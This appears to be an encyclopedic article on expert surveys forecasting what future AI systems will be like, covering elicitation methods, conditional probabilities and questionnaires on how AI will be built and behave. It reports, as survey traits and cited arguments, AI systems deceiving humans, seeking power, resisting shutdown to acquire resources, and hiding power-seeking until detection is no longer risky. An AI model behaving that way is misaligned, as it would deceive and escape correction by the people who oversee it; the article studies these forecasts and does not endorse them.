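# Expert Forecasts of What Future AI Systems Will Be Like

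## What it means to forecast the character of an AI system

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are the judgments of researchers and other specialists about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Most are about when human-level AI will exist. A smaller number are about what the first such system will be like, including whether it will be an enlarged language model, pursue its own goals, or explain itself truthfully. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more text.

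Surveys about when advanced AI will arrive go back at least to 1973, when almost all of the British and American computer scientists in a study by Donald Michie expected human-level computing to be more than twenty years away. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed these surveys in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Many later surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but they define it differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2014) used the term for a system that matches or beats the typical person in most human professions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

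An occurrence question is about whether or when a stated system or event will come about, while a character question is about what a future system will be like, meaning its construction, behaviour, limits or trustworthiness. Grace and colleagues included both in their survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their main occurrence question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become feasible, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Their character questions, whose answers can't be inferred from that date, included whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

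Older classifications of AI predictions did not separate claims about character from other claims. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans, and a mixed group of "issues and metastatements". Claims about character appear in more than one of these categories. The mixed group includes the claim that AIs in general will show certain, possibly dangerous, behaviours, but also a claim about construction, that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology (the theory of knowledge). One of the scenarios forecasts mass unemployment on the premise that an AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, so the system's character is an assumption behind the forecast.

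### How researchers draw out the answers

Elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing out people's judgments, often as probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea with the example of astronomers, who predict eclipses centuries ahead. It then warned that technology is harder to predict and that most surveys about when AI will arrive had strong sampling bias.

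Canvassing collects views, often as free text, from invited experts without treating them as a random sample. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts, of whom 386 responded to at least part of the canvassing and 251 wrote an answer to its open-ended question. Percentages from such an exercise describe only the people who replied. The written answers are useful because a respondent may describe a kind of system that the organisers had not thought of.

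Respondents choose among fixed answers in a closed question and answer in their own words in an open one. The choice of format can change the results substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% of respondents who saw it on a list of five options, but named by only 35% of those who had no list. Only 8% of the people with the list gave an answer outside it, compared with 43% of the people without one. Survey researchers call this a framing effect, which means that a question's wording or format changes the answers even though its subject is the same.

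Character questions are probably more prone to this problem than date questions. The possible answers to "when?" are calendar years, but whoever writes a closed question about what a system will be like has to think of the possible traits first, and a trait they didn't think of cannot appear in the results.

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually report the median, often with the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. Some forecasting panels also include superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually about world events.

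To score a forecast, someone has to decide what the true answer turned out to be. This step is called resolution, and its rule should be fixed in advance. For example, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, resolves when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. Questions about an AI system's character more often lack an outside event that could settle them, so some researchers use panel resolution, in which the expert panel itself later votes on the answer.

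### Four kinds of character

People can check some claims about an AI system's character more fully than others once the system is running. It helps to separate claims about how the system is built, how it behaves, what its limits are, and its trustworthiness or inner states.

Construction means how the system is built, for example as a scaled-up language model, on a new design, or as a bundle of specialised programs. The developers of a finished system know this, but outsiders may not, because companies keep many of their techniques secret. Even two experts who knew every detail of a system could disagree about whether it is an enlarged language model or something new. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a camp that expects today's designs to suffice once developers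 enlarge them, but that camp also allows for incremental design changes and for additions such as tool use and document retrieval.

Behaviour is what the system does, such as whether it finds unexpected ways to reach a goal or tries to gain power. People can observe it directly, but only in situations that have already come up, and forecasts are usually meant to cover more than those. A record of good behaviour may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system with troublesome long-term objectives might behave well long after its release, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of detection.

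A system's limits are the things it cannot do. A single success disproves a supposed limit, but even after many failures, a better version might succeed. Sarma and colleagues report failures in existing models on tasks unlike their training data and in reasoning over many steps. Researchers disagree about whether these are fundamental limits or problems that further scaling will fix.

The hardest claims to settle concern trustworthiness and inner states, such as whether a system understands what it writes, whether it is planning, and whether it explains its own reasons correctly. In their 2028 question, Grace and colleagues took "true reasons" to mean that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Checking this requires independent knowledge of the internal process, which a plausible explanation does not provide. Carlsmith makes a similar point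 about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He writes that such a system might do something like planning as it produces text, but that the text would not necessarily show it. On understanding, Sarma and colleagues recount the dispute over "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that produce fluent language by matching patterns without comprehension. Opponents reply that this underrates what pattern-matching can achieve at scale. Both sides have seen the same kind of output for years, and it has not settled the dispute.

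Some of these disputes can still yield a testable forecast. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version of a philosophical claim. They apply this to the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement about a formal system that the system itself cannot prove. Lucas's argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, so no performance could refute it. They extract the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs, which does claim a limit that people can look for. This prediction is much weaker than what Lucas meant, and they acknowledge that an author may disown a prediction that others extract.

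### Arrival and trait as separate factors

A conditional forecast is a forecast on the assumption that something else has happened. Grace and colleagues used one when they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. For a character question the natural assumption is that the system has arrived. The relation between the two types of question is then:

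P(system with the trait by year t) = P(arrival by t) × P(trait, given arrival by t)

The first factor on the right is the answer to an occurrence question, and the second is the answer to a character question. The formula is the definition of conditional probability and holds for any trait, as long as both factors refer to the same system and year.

Suppose that two experts consider whether the first human-level AI will arrive by 2040 and pursue goals of its own. Both answer 20%. They could have reached that number like this:

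| | Arrival by 2040 | Trait, given arrival | Arrival with the trait | Arrival without the trait | No arrival by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert B | 25% | 80% | 20% | 5% | 75% |

Expert A thinks there is a 40% chance that the system will arrive by a given date and a 50% chance that it will have goals of its own if it does. Expert B puts these chances at 25% and 80%. If a survey asked only for the probability that the system will arrive by then and have goals of its own, both would answer 20% and appear to agree. Expert C, who puts arrival at 80% but shares A's view of the trait, would answer 40%, twice A's figure, though the two disagree only about whether the system will arrive in time.

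The second factor, the conditional probability, can also change with the year. Sarma and colleagues find that people who expect scaling current designs to be enough place artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most valuable work, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. People who expect deep learning, the method behind current systems, to hit fundamental limits place it in the 2050s or later. An early arrival would therefore be evidence that the system is an enlarged language model. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and be 90% sure that a system arriving by then would be an enlarged language model, for a product of 18%. For 2050, the same forecaster might say 70% and 40%, for a product of 28%. The product rises and the conditional probability falls by more than half, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. If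 a question about character doesn't specify a year, each respondent has to choose one without stating it.

Surveys can also nearly eliminate the first factor by naming a year instead of an event. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits of state-of-the-art systems in 2043, and some system will almost certainly be the state of the art by then.

Carlsmith's study multiplies probabilities in this way for "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand strategically what power over people and the world would bring. He put 65% on such systems becoming possible and affordable to build by 2070. Given that, he put 80% on there being strong incentives to build them. Given both, he put 40% on it being much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that would still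 look attractive to deploy. These three probabilities multiply to about 21%. After his remaining steps, he estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by this route, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

He also lists ways in which chains like this mislead. People struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. They hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the product. The conclusion may also come true by a route outside the chain. He answers sceptics that a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many conditions it depends on. With only two factors, the reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the product only a little, but people still struggle to imagine that the first step has come true. An expert who doubts that human-level AI will come by 2040 must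 still imagine a world in which it did, and judge what the AI in that world is like.

### The case for forecasting only capabilities

In a 2015 review, updated through July 2016, Muehlhauser thought that forecasters should mostly set aside how AI systems are built, because what matters for risks and benefits is "what machines can do, not how they do it". He also thought capabilities are probably easier to forecast over long periods than technical solutions, because economic and other incentives to achieve a capability are stronger than those to achieve it in a particular way. For example, it is easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which computing architecture will supply it.

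A forecast of what AI will be able to do comes true if any one of several technical routes works, while a forecast of how it will be built needs a particular route to get there first. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar when they tested Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, by imagining alternative histories. They could find few reliable ways to break the trend as long as technological civilisation endured. Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI accordingly does not specify how the machine is built. The machine must match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, with at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

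The argument is weaker against the other kinds of character because incentives favour some traits as well as capabilities, which makes those traits easier to forecast. Carlsmith's 80% rests largely on this reasoning. He expects developers to want systems that plan because planning is useful for so many tasks. His remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, will do the work just as well.

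Traits also affect how dangerous a given level of capability is. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but, unlike a power-seeking system, does not try to stop the cleanup. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system could meet an economic definition of AGI and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns. Two systems that do the same jobs equally well might therefore need quite different precautions. Some policies also depend on traits. Anderson and Rainie's respondents urged governments to adopt measures such as "algorithmic contestability", which would let people challenge decisions that an algorithm makes about them. Such a challenge would mean little if nobody could find out why the algorithm made its decision.

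The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, add stricter precautions when a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities, which is close to what Muehlhauser recommended. His argument is a sound reason to be less confident in forecasts of how AI systems will be built than in forecasts of what they will be able to do. Forecasts of how they will be built are still needed, because the dates experts give for AGI depend heavily on whether they think current designs will lead to it.

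### Definitions that already contain traits

In practice the two types of question overlap, because the definition of the system may already determine part of its character. The Metaculus question is about dates, yet it requires "a single unified software system". That system must pass a demanding conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. It must also be integrated enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an exam problem, a condition meant to exclude a set of specialised programs cobbled together. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI has no such condition. It refers to "unaided machines", in the plural, so a collection of specialised machines would count.

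Other definitions go further. Sarma and colleagues list some based on the share of economically valuable work a system can do, and another based on its ability to form and pursue complex goals independently. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems requires them to plan. Even a definition based only on jobs has implications for character. Muehlhauser points out that a machine that has only just matched people in the last occupation will probably be far better than people at most of the others, so anyone who forecasts HLMI under such a definition is also forecasting a machine with very uneven abilities.

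If a trait is part of the definition of an AI system, its probability given that the system arrives is 100%, and any doubt about the trait lowers the probability of arrival instead. Suppose a forecaster expects a bundle of specialised programs to pass all four Metaculus tests within a year, but expects a single unified system to take twenty. Because the Metaculus question requires a unified system, the forecaster should enter twenty years, and a reader who sees only that entry will conclude that the forecaster thinks capable AI is far away.

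## Questionnaires on how human-level AI will be built

The Metaculus question requires a single unified system but doesn't specify which techniques it should use. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked researchers about those techniques at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington DC. At least three larger questionnaires on how human-level AI will be built followed between 2011 and 2025. All four used closed questions, but no two had the same answer options.

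### One technique or several

Twenty-one people answered the 2009 survey. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes eleven of them as academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent institutes, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively working on AI.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) took the procedure for *How long until human-level AI?* largely from climate science. They adapted it from several earlier elicitations, in particular a 2006 study by Morgan, Adams and Keith on aerosol forcing, the warming or cooling effect of particles in the air. In this type of elicitation, a small number of specialists each give a range of values with probabilities attached. An analyst can then see how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree, both of which a pooled average would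 hide.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes one such questionnaire in *AGI-09 Survey*. Participants estimated when AI would reach each of four milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass as human. For each milestone, they gave a best estimate and the years by which they put the chance of reaching it at 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. Everyone answered the same set of questions, then follow-up questions chosen for them individually.

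The survey listed eight options for how the first AGI might be built. Seven were single techniques: neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory, and a large store of hand-coded knowledge. The eighth, which a majority favoured, was an "integrative design" that would combine several of them. No single technique had strong support from more than a few people, although probability theory did better than the others.

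The integrative option had an advantage over the other options because it could include all of them. Participants could choose it if they expected a system built mainly from neural networks with a knowledge base attached, or if they had no idea which technique would matter. The majority for this option is reasonable evidence that these researchers doubted any one technique on the list would be enough, but we can infer little from it about the combination they had in mind.

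Another question was whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one or only a minimal one. A few participants strongly favoured robotics as the way to AGI, and the rest thought it was probably unnecessary.

A question about funding may show more about how participants expected human-level AI to be built than the list did. When asked how funding of $100 billion a year would change their predicted dates, participants moved them by only a few years. (On some forms a typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion.) Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Someone who expected larger versions of existing programs to reach human level would presumably have expected that much money to help a great deal, since it buys computers. Participants could not have expressed that view through the list, because none of its eight options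 mentioned computing power or data.

AI Impacts warns that the attendees were probably highly selected for optimism about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Their views on how it will be built may also have been unusual, since a conference about building general intelligence directly is likely to attract people who are already designing complete systems.

### Likeness to the human brain

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on machine intelligence and gave participants an informal poll. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 35 forms were returned, a response rate of about 41%. The poll defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to take a person's place in almost any kind of mental work, even work that depends on social skills, common sense or creativity in science.

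One question asked how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain, and told respondents to circle the most likely option:

| Option on the form | Answers |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation, or "uploading") | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial (related to the brain as planes are to birds) | 12 |

Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works as the original did. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the split is statistically indistinguishable from an even one, which would put about 10.7 of the 32 answers in each row. A chi-squared test gives a value of 1.0, meaning that random choice among the three options would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time.

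With so few answers, however, the test could have missed a clear preference. If 16 people had circled one option and 8 each of the others, the result would still not have been significant at the conventional threshold. The poll therefore rules out a near-consensus among these participants but can't show that opinion was evenly divided. Sandberg and Bostrom also found no significant difference between philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else, but this means little with so few answers.

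Because respondents circled only one option for the machine's likeness to the brain, their answers also don't show how confident they were. For the question about the machine's consequences, they gave a probability for each outcome from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The pooled answers peaked at both ends, and Sandberg and Bostrom could see that many individuals had given substantial weight to both extremes, rather than dividing into optimists and pessimists. The 12 people who circled "completely artificial" may have been sure of it, or may have thought it only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

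The boundaries between the options are also unclear. An artificial neural network takes its name and basic idea from the brain, but its training has little to do with how a child learns. So two respondents who expected the same network could reasonably have chosen different answers.

Sandberg and Bostrom contrast their flat result with the strong preference for integrative designs at AGI-09, and note that the earlier survey listed more methods. The two results are compatible, since a machine that combines several techniques can be close to the brain or far from it. They advise taking their own results "with a large grain of salt", because the sample was small and self-selected and included visiting groups whose members probably thought alike.

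### Contributions from seventeen approaches

Bostrom's next questionnaire, with Vincent Müller, reached far more people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent it to about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 responses, or 31%. The groups answered at very different rates:

- 43 of 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of large claims about progress
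- 72 of 111 participants in two AGI conferences held in Oxford in December 2012
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 29 of 100 highly cited living AI authors

In this questionnaire, HLMI meant a machine at least as good as a typical person at most professions. The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to its development. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. The middle column below groups the options by kind and was not on the questionnaire.

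| Approach | Kind of option | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | Discipline | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | Overall design | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | Technique | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | Technique | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | Resource | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | Resource | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | Overall design | 34.9% |
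| Methods that are still completely unknown | Unlisted | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | Overall design | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | Technique | 29.0% |
| Other methods that some investigator already knows | Unlisted | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | Technique | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | Discipline | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | Rejection of all | 17.8% |
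| Swarm intelligence | Technique | 13.6% |
| Robotics | Discipline | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | Technique | 2.6% |

The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. Many of the options are compatible with one another. Cognitive science is an academic discipline, a neural network is a technique, and hardware and datasets are resources that a technique uses. Someone who expected a very large neural network, trained on huge amounts of data with fast computers, would have needed to tick three boxes. The published totals do not show how many people ticked all three. The share could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%, which is the share that ticked datasets.

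Nearly a third of respondents allowed for methods that nobody had yet thought of, which suggests they considered the list incomplete. It is harder to interpret the 17.8%, about 30 people, who ticked "no method will ever contribute". Only two people answered "never" when the next question asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. Most of the 30 therefore either skipped that question or gave a date for something they had just said no method would help bring about. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough.

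The groups differed sharply on only one option, whole brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI conference group and none of the highly cited authors. The overall figure was as high as 29% because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and about two-thirds of the ticks for emulation. The gap between the two groups is far too large to be an accident of sampling, but only 29 highly cited authors responded, so the zero does not prove that prominent researchers unanimously rejected the idea. If one in ten of all such authors had favoured it, a random sample of 29 would still contain no supporters about 5% of the time.

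Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to prime respondents to think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive, rather than to learn how it would be built. They call the list of approaches an eclectic mix and write that "the particular options are not of much significance". Everyone received this question before the date question, so there was no unprimed group for comparison, and it is unknown whether the priming improved the forecasts.

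Their other purpose was to see whether people who favoured a particular approach gave different dates. Someone who thinks a machine needs a body to become intelligent might, for example, expect a longer wait. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlations. This does not necessarily contradict Sarma and colleagues' finding that dates depend heavily on whether a forecaster thinks current designs are enough, because the 2012 list had no option for that belief. A person who ticked "artificial neural networks" might have thought that existing networks only needed to be larger, or that they needed decades of new theory.

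### Whether scaling is enough

By 2025 the main dispute was whether scaling current architectures would suffice, which Sarma and colleagues regard as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, covered it in a survey for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

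The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives this as 76% of all 475 researchers, but the true base may be smaller, because respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025), the survey report's chapter on exaggerated claims about AI, gives a share of 36% for the questions on that theme. If 36% also answered the AGI questions, the 76% would represent about 130 people. Both this chapter and the one on embodied AI caution readers about this self-selection.

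Respondents with different beliefs could also give the same answer, because the survey question combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that, if it does, scaling will have been the route. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away and one who expects it within five years from a new design will both call it very unlikely that scaling will produce AGI, but only the second has forecast what the system will be like. Respondents could also call scaling unlikely and still consider it the leading possibility, for example if they gave it a 30% chance and each of ten other routes less than 10%.

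The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the result to language models, while the survey asked about current AI approaches in general. The headline is partly fair, because if scaling every current approach would fail, scaling language models alone would fail too. But a respondent who expects the first AGI to be a language model with a new kind of long-term memory would also be among the 76%, without being sceptical about language models. According to The Decoder, the panel named missing pieces of this sort, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events.

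RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. The AAAI survey also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logical relations that people can read, whereas a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numerical connections until its output improves. Of those who answered, 61.8% put the minimum at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or below.

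It is unclear whether these are percentages of lines of code, computing time, the number of reasoning steps that follow explicit rules, or something else. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes several ways of combining neural and symbolic methods, and each would give a different count. In Program-Aided Language, a language model translates a problem into computer code, symbolic machinery runs the code, and the model puts the result back into words. The Go program AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which branches of a symbolic tree of moves to search. Either system might count as mostly neural or mostly symbolic, depending on which part one measures.

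Supporters of combining neural networks with symbolic methods hold that networks make up facts and handle unfamiliar questions badly, and that explicit rules would make their reasoning reliable and open to inspection. The usual reply is *The bitter lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that since the 1950s, methods that simply use more data and computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Sutton told the journal Nature in 2025 that adding a manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Critics of the essay answer that some of the best systems already combine the two approaches, such as the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

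The survey can't settle the argument, and its sample probably affected how many respondents favoured each side. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in corporate research, where much of the work on the largest models takes place. Company researchers might know more about what scaling can still achieve, but they also have a commercial interest in believing it will work.

### Why a popular answer is not a probable one

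The 39.6% for neural networks in Müller and Bostrom's table is the share of experts who ticked that box, not the probability that human-level AI will be a neural network. Two groups of 100 experts could give that the same average probability, 40%, and still produce different results. If every expert in a group gives it a 40% chance and considers every other approach less likely, all 100 might tick the box, for a result of 100%. If 40 are certain that it will be a neural network and 60 are certain that it won't, the result might be 40%.

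"Contribute" also refers to the research, not the finished machine. Cognitive science could inspire an important idea and leave no recognisable trace in the resulting system, so a respondent could tick the most popular box in the table without predicting anything about what HLMI will be like.

Sandberg and Bostrom's form had already used a better format for a different question, about what kind of organisation would develop human-level AI. It asked for a probability for each option and included a box marked "other (please specify)". One suggestion there was that human-level AI would emerge by accident from a project on narrow AI, meaning AI for a specific task. This describes how the system would be built, but none of the questionnaires' lists of techniques had a place for it. The question about the brain, on the same form, didn't ask for probabilities or include a box for other answers.

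Boxes for unlisted answers do not fully solve the problem, since far fewer people volunteer an answer than choose one from a list, as the Pew election poll showed. Müller and Bostrom's two "other" options show how many respondents thought something was missing, but not what it was. Respondents to the AAAI question about symbolic AI could only give an amount for that one ingredient. A researcher who thought the missing piece was neither a network nor a set of rules would therefore have to enter a low number, just like a researcher who thought nothing was missing.

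These faults matter most in comparisons between questionnaires. The majorities for integrative designs in 2009 and for a large symbolic component in 2025 do not establish a stable expert opinion in favour of mixtures, because the two questionnaires differed in their samples, their options and the system they covered. Comparisons within a single questionnaire are safer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of the AGI conference group and none of the highly cited authors chose whole brain emulation. Both groups saw the same 17 options, so gaps in the list cannot easily explain the difference.

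## Questionnaires on how future AI systems will behave

The largest set of expert answers about behaviour comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which Grace and colleagues asked the questions about 2028 and 2043. AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a revised account in 2025. The 2016 and 2022 surveys in the series asked mainly about dates and consequences. The questions on traits were new in 2023, so there are no earlier answers for comparison.

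### Who answered

The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts first ran a trial, offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to a second group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on a particular question.

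Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to respond. Most of the characteristics checked had no significant association with when people expected HLMI or how they thought it would turn out. Grace and colleagues did not report the same check for the trait questions. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more there, since those researchers see how the newest systems behave first.

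Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the sample. It also means that most respondents were forecasting things they had not thought about a great deal.

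Each person received a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes. Each 2043 trait has between 649 and 667 usable answers, and the 2028 question has 912. Because the selection was random, the people who answered each question should resemble the full group of respondents. With about 650 answers, the sampling error on a percentage is at most four points either way. That margin does not account for differences between respondents and the 85% who did not reply.

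Random selection also lets researchers give different people different wordings of a question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes this as a way to check whether views hold up when the wording changes. Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their questions on dates and on human extinction, but they report no alternative wordings for the traits.

### Eleven traits of AI systems in 2043

The survey listed eleven traits and asked, for each one, how probable it was that "at least some" state-of-the-art systems would have it in 2043. Respondents chose from five steps between "very unlikely" and "very likely", with "even chance" in the middle for probabilities of 40% to 60%. The traits were ones that people often connect with risk. They concerned alignment (whether a system's goals match what people want), trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction, capabilities, and how easily users can get round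 a system's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Six of the eleven were:

| Trait of at least some systems in 2043 | Result |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% answered "likely" or "very likely" |
| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% answered "likely" or "very likely" |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% answered "likely" or "very likely" |
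| Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median answer "even chance" |
| Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, without humans intending this | Median answer "even chance" or higher |
| Take actions to attain power | Median answer below "even chance", the lowest of the eleven |

These percentages are again shares of respondents, not probabilities. "Likely" starts at a probability of 60%, and no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" for any trait. Respondents' average probability that systems will find unexpected ways to achieve goals could therefore be anywhere from about 49% to 90%.

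Grace and colleagues find it notable that power-seeking came last, because it is arguably the most sinister trait on the list and is central to arguments for extinction-level danger such as Carlsmith's. Respondents disagreed even about this trait, perhaps partly because the wording does not specify how much power a system would have to seek. One respondent may have imagined a program that obtains extra computing time for its task without permission, and another a program that tries to take control of a government.

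Other traits specify how often the behaviour occurs, and they set very different standards. The deception trait comes true if one system occasionally deceives people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks how that could possibly not happen by 2043. Frequent surprise is a higher standard, and it depends partly on users, who may stop being surprised by a behaviour once they are used to it.

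thezvi also objects that the trait answers are "not even close to a consistent set of probability distributions", and asks readers to consider which traits imply which others. If one trait guarantees another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The clearest candidate for a conflict is between finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, which most respondents expected, and seeking power, which the median respondent doubted. More money, computing power or influence helps with almost any goal, so a resourceful system might well try to get some.

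In a separate set of questions, the survey presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument. Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. His argument also covers the difficulty of specifying what people want. Of the 1,322 people who rated it, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or to one of the most important in the field. But respondents could consider the problem important without thinking it probable. They could also expect future systems to be resourceful and still doubt that they will seek power, because resourcefulness does not logically guarantee power-seeking.

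### What "at least some" does to the answers

An answer to a question about "at least some" systems gives the chance that one or more of them will have the trait. That chance can be high even if any particular system probably won't have it. Suppose there are 20 state-of-the-art systems in 2043 and each independently has a 10% chance of having some trait. The chance that none of them has it is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one does is about 88%.

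In general, for n independent systems that each have the trait with probability p:

P(at least one has the trait) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance for each system | At least one of 5 | At least one of 20 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | More than 99.9% |

A respondent who thought each of 20 independent systems had a 5% chance of having the trait should have answered "likely", and one who put the chance at 11% should have answered "very likely". The survey didn't specify how many systems would count as state-of-the-art, so two people with the same view of each system could give different answers because one was thinking of five systems and the other of a hundred.

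Real systems are not independent, since developers use similar methods and data. If either all 20 systems or none had the trait, the chance of at least one having it would stay at 10%. If the systems came from four developers, and each developer's systems either all had the trait or all lacked it, independently of the other developers' systems, the chance would be 34%. A respondent who thinks any single system has a 10% chance of having the trait could therefore answer anywhere from 10% to 88%, depending on how similar they expect the systems to be.

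The 82.3% result is therefore weak evidence of how a typical system will behave. It is consistent with either nearly all systems or only a few finding unexpected ways to reach their goals.

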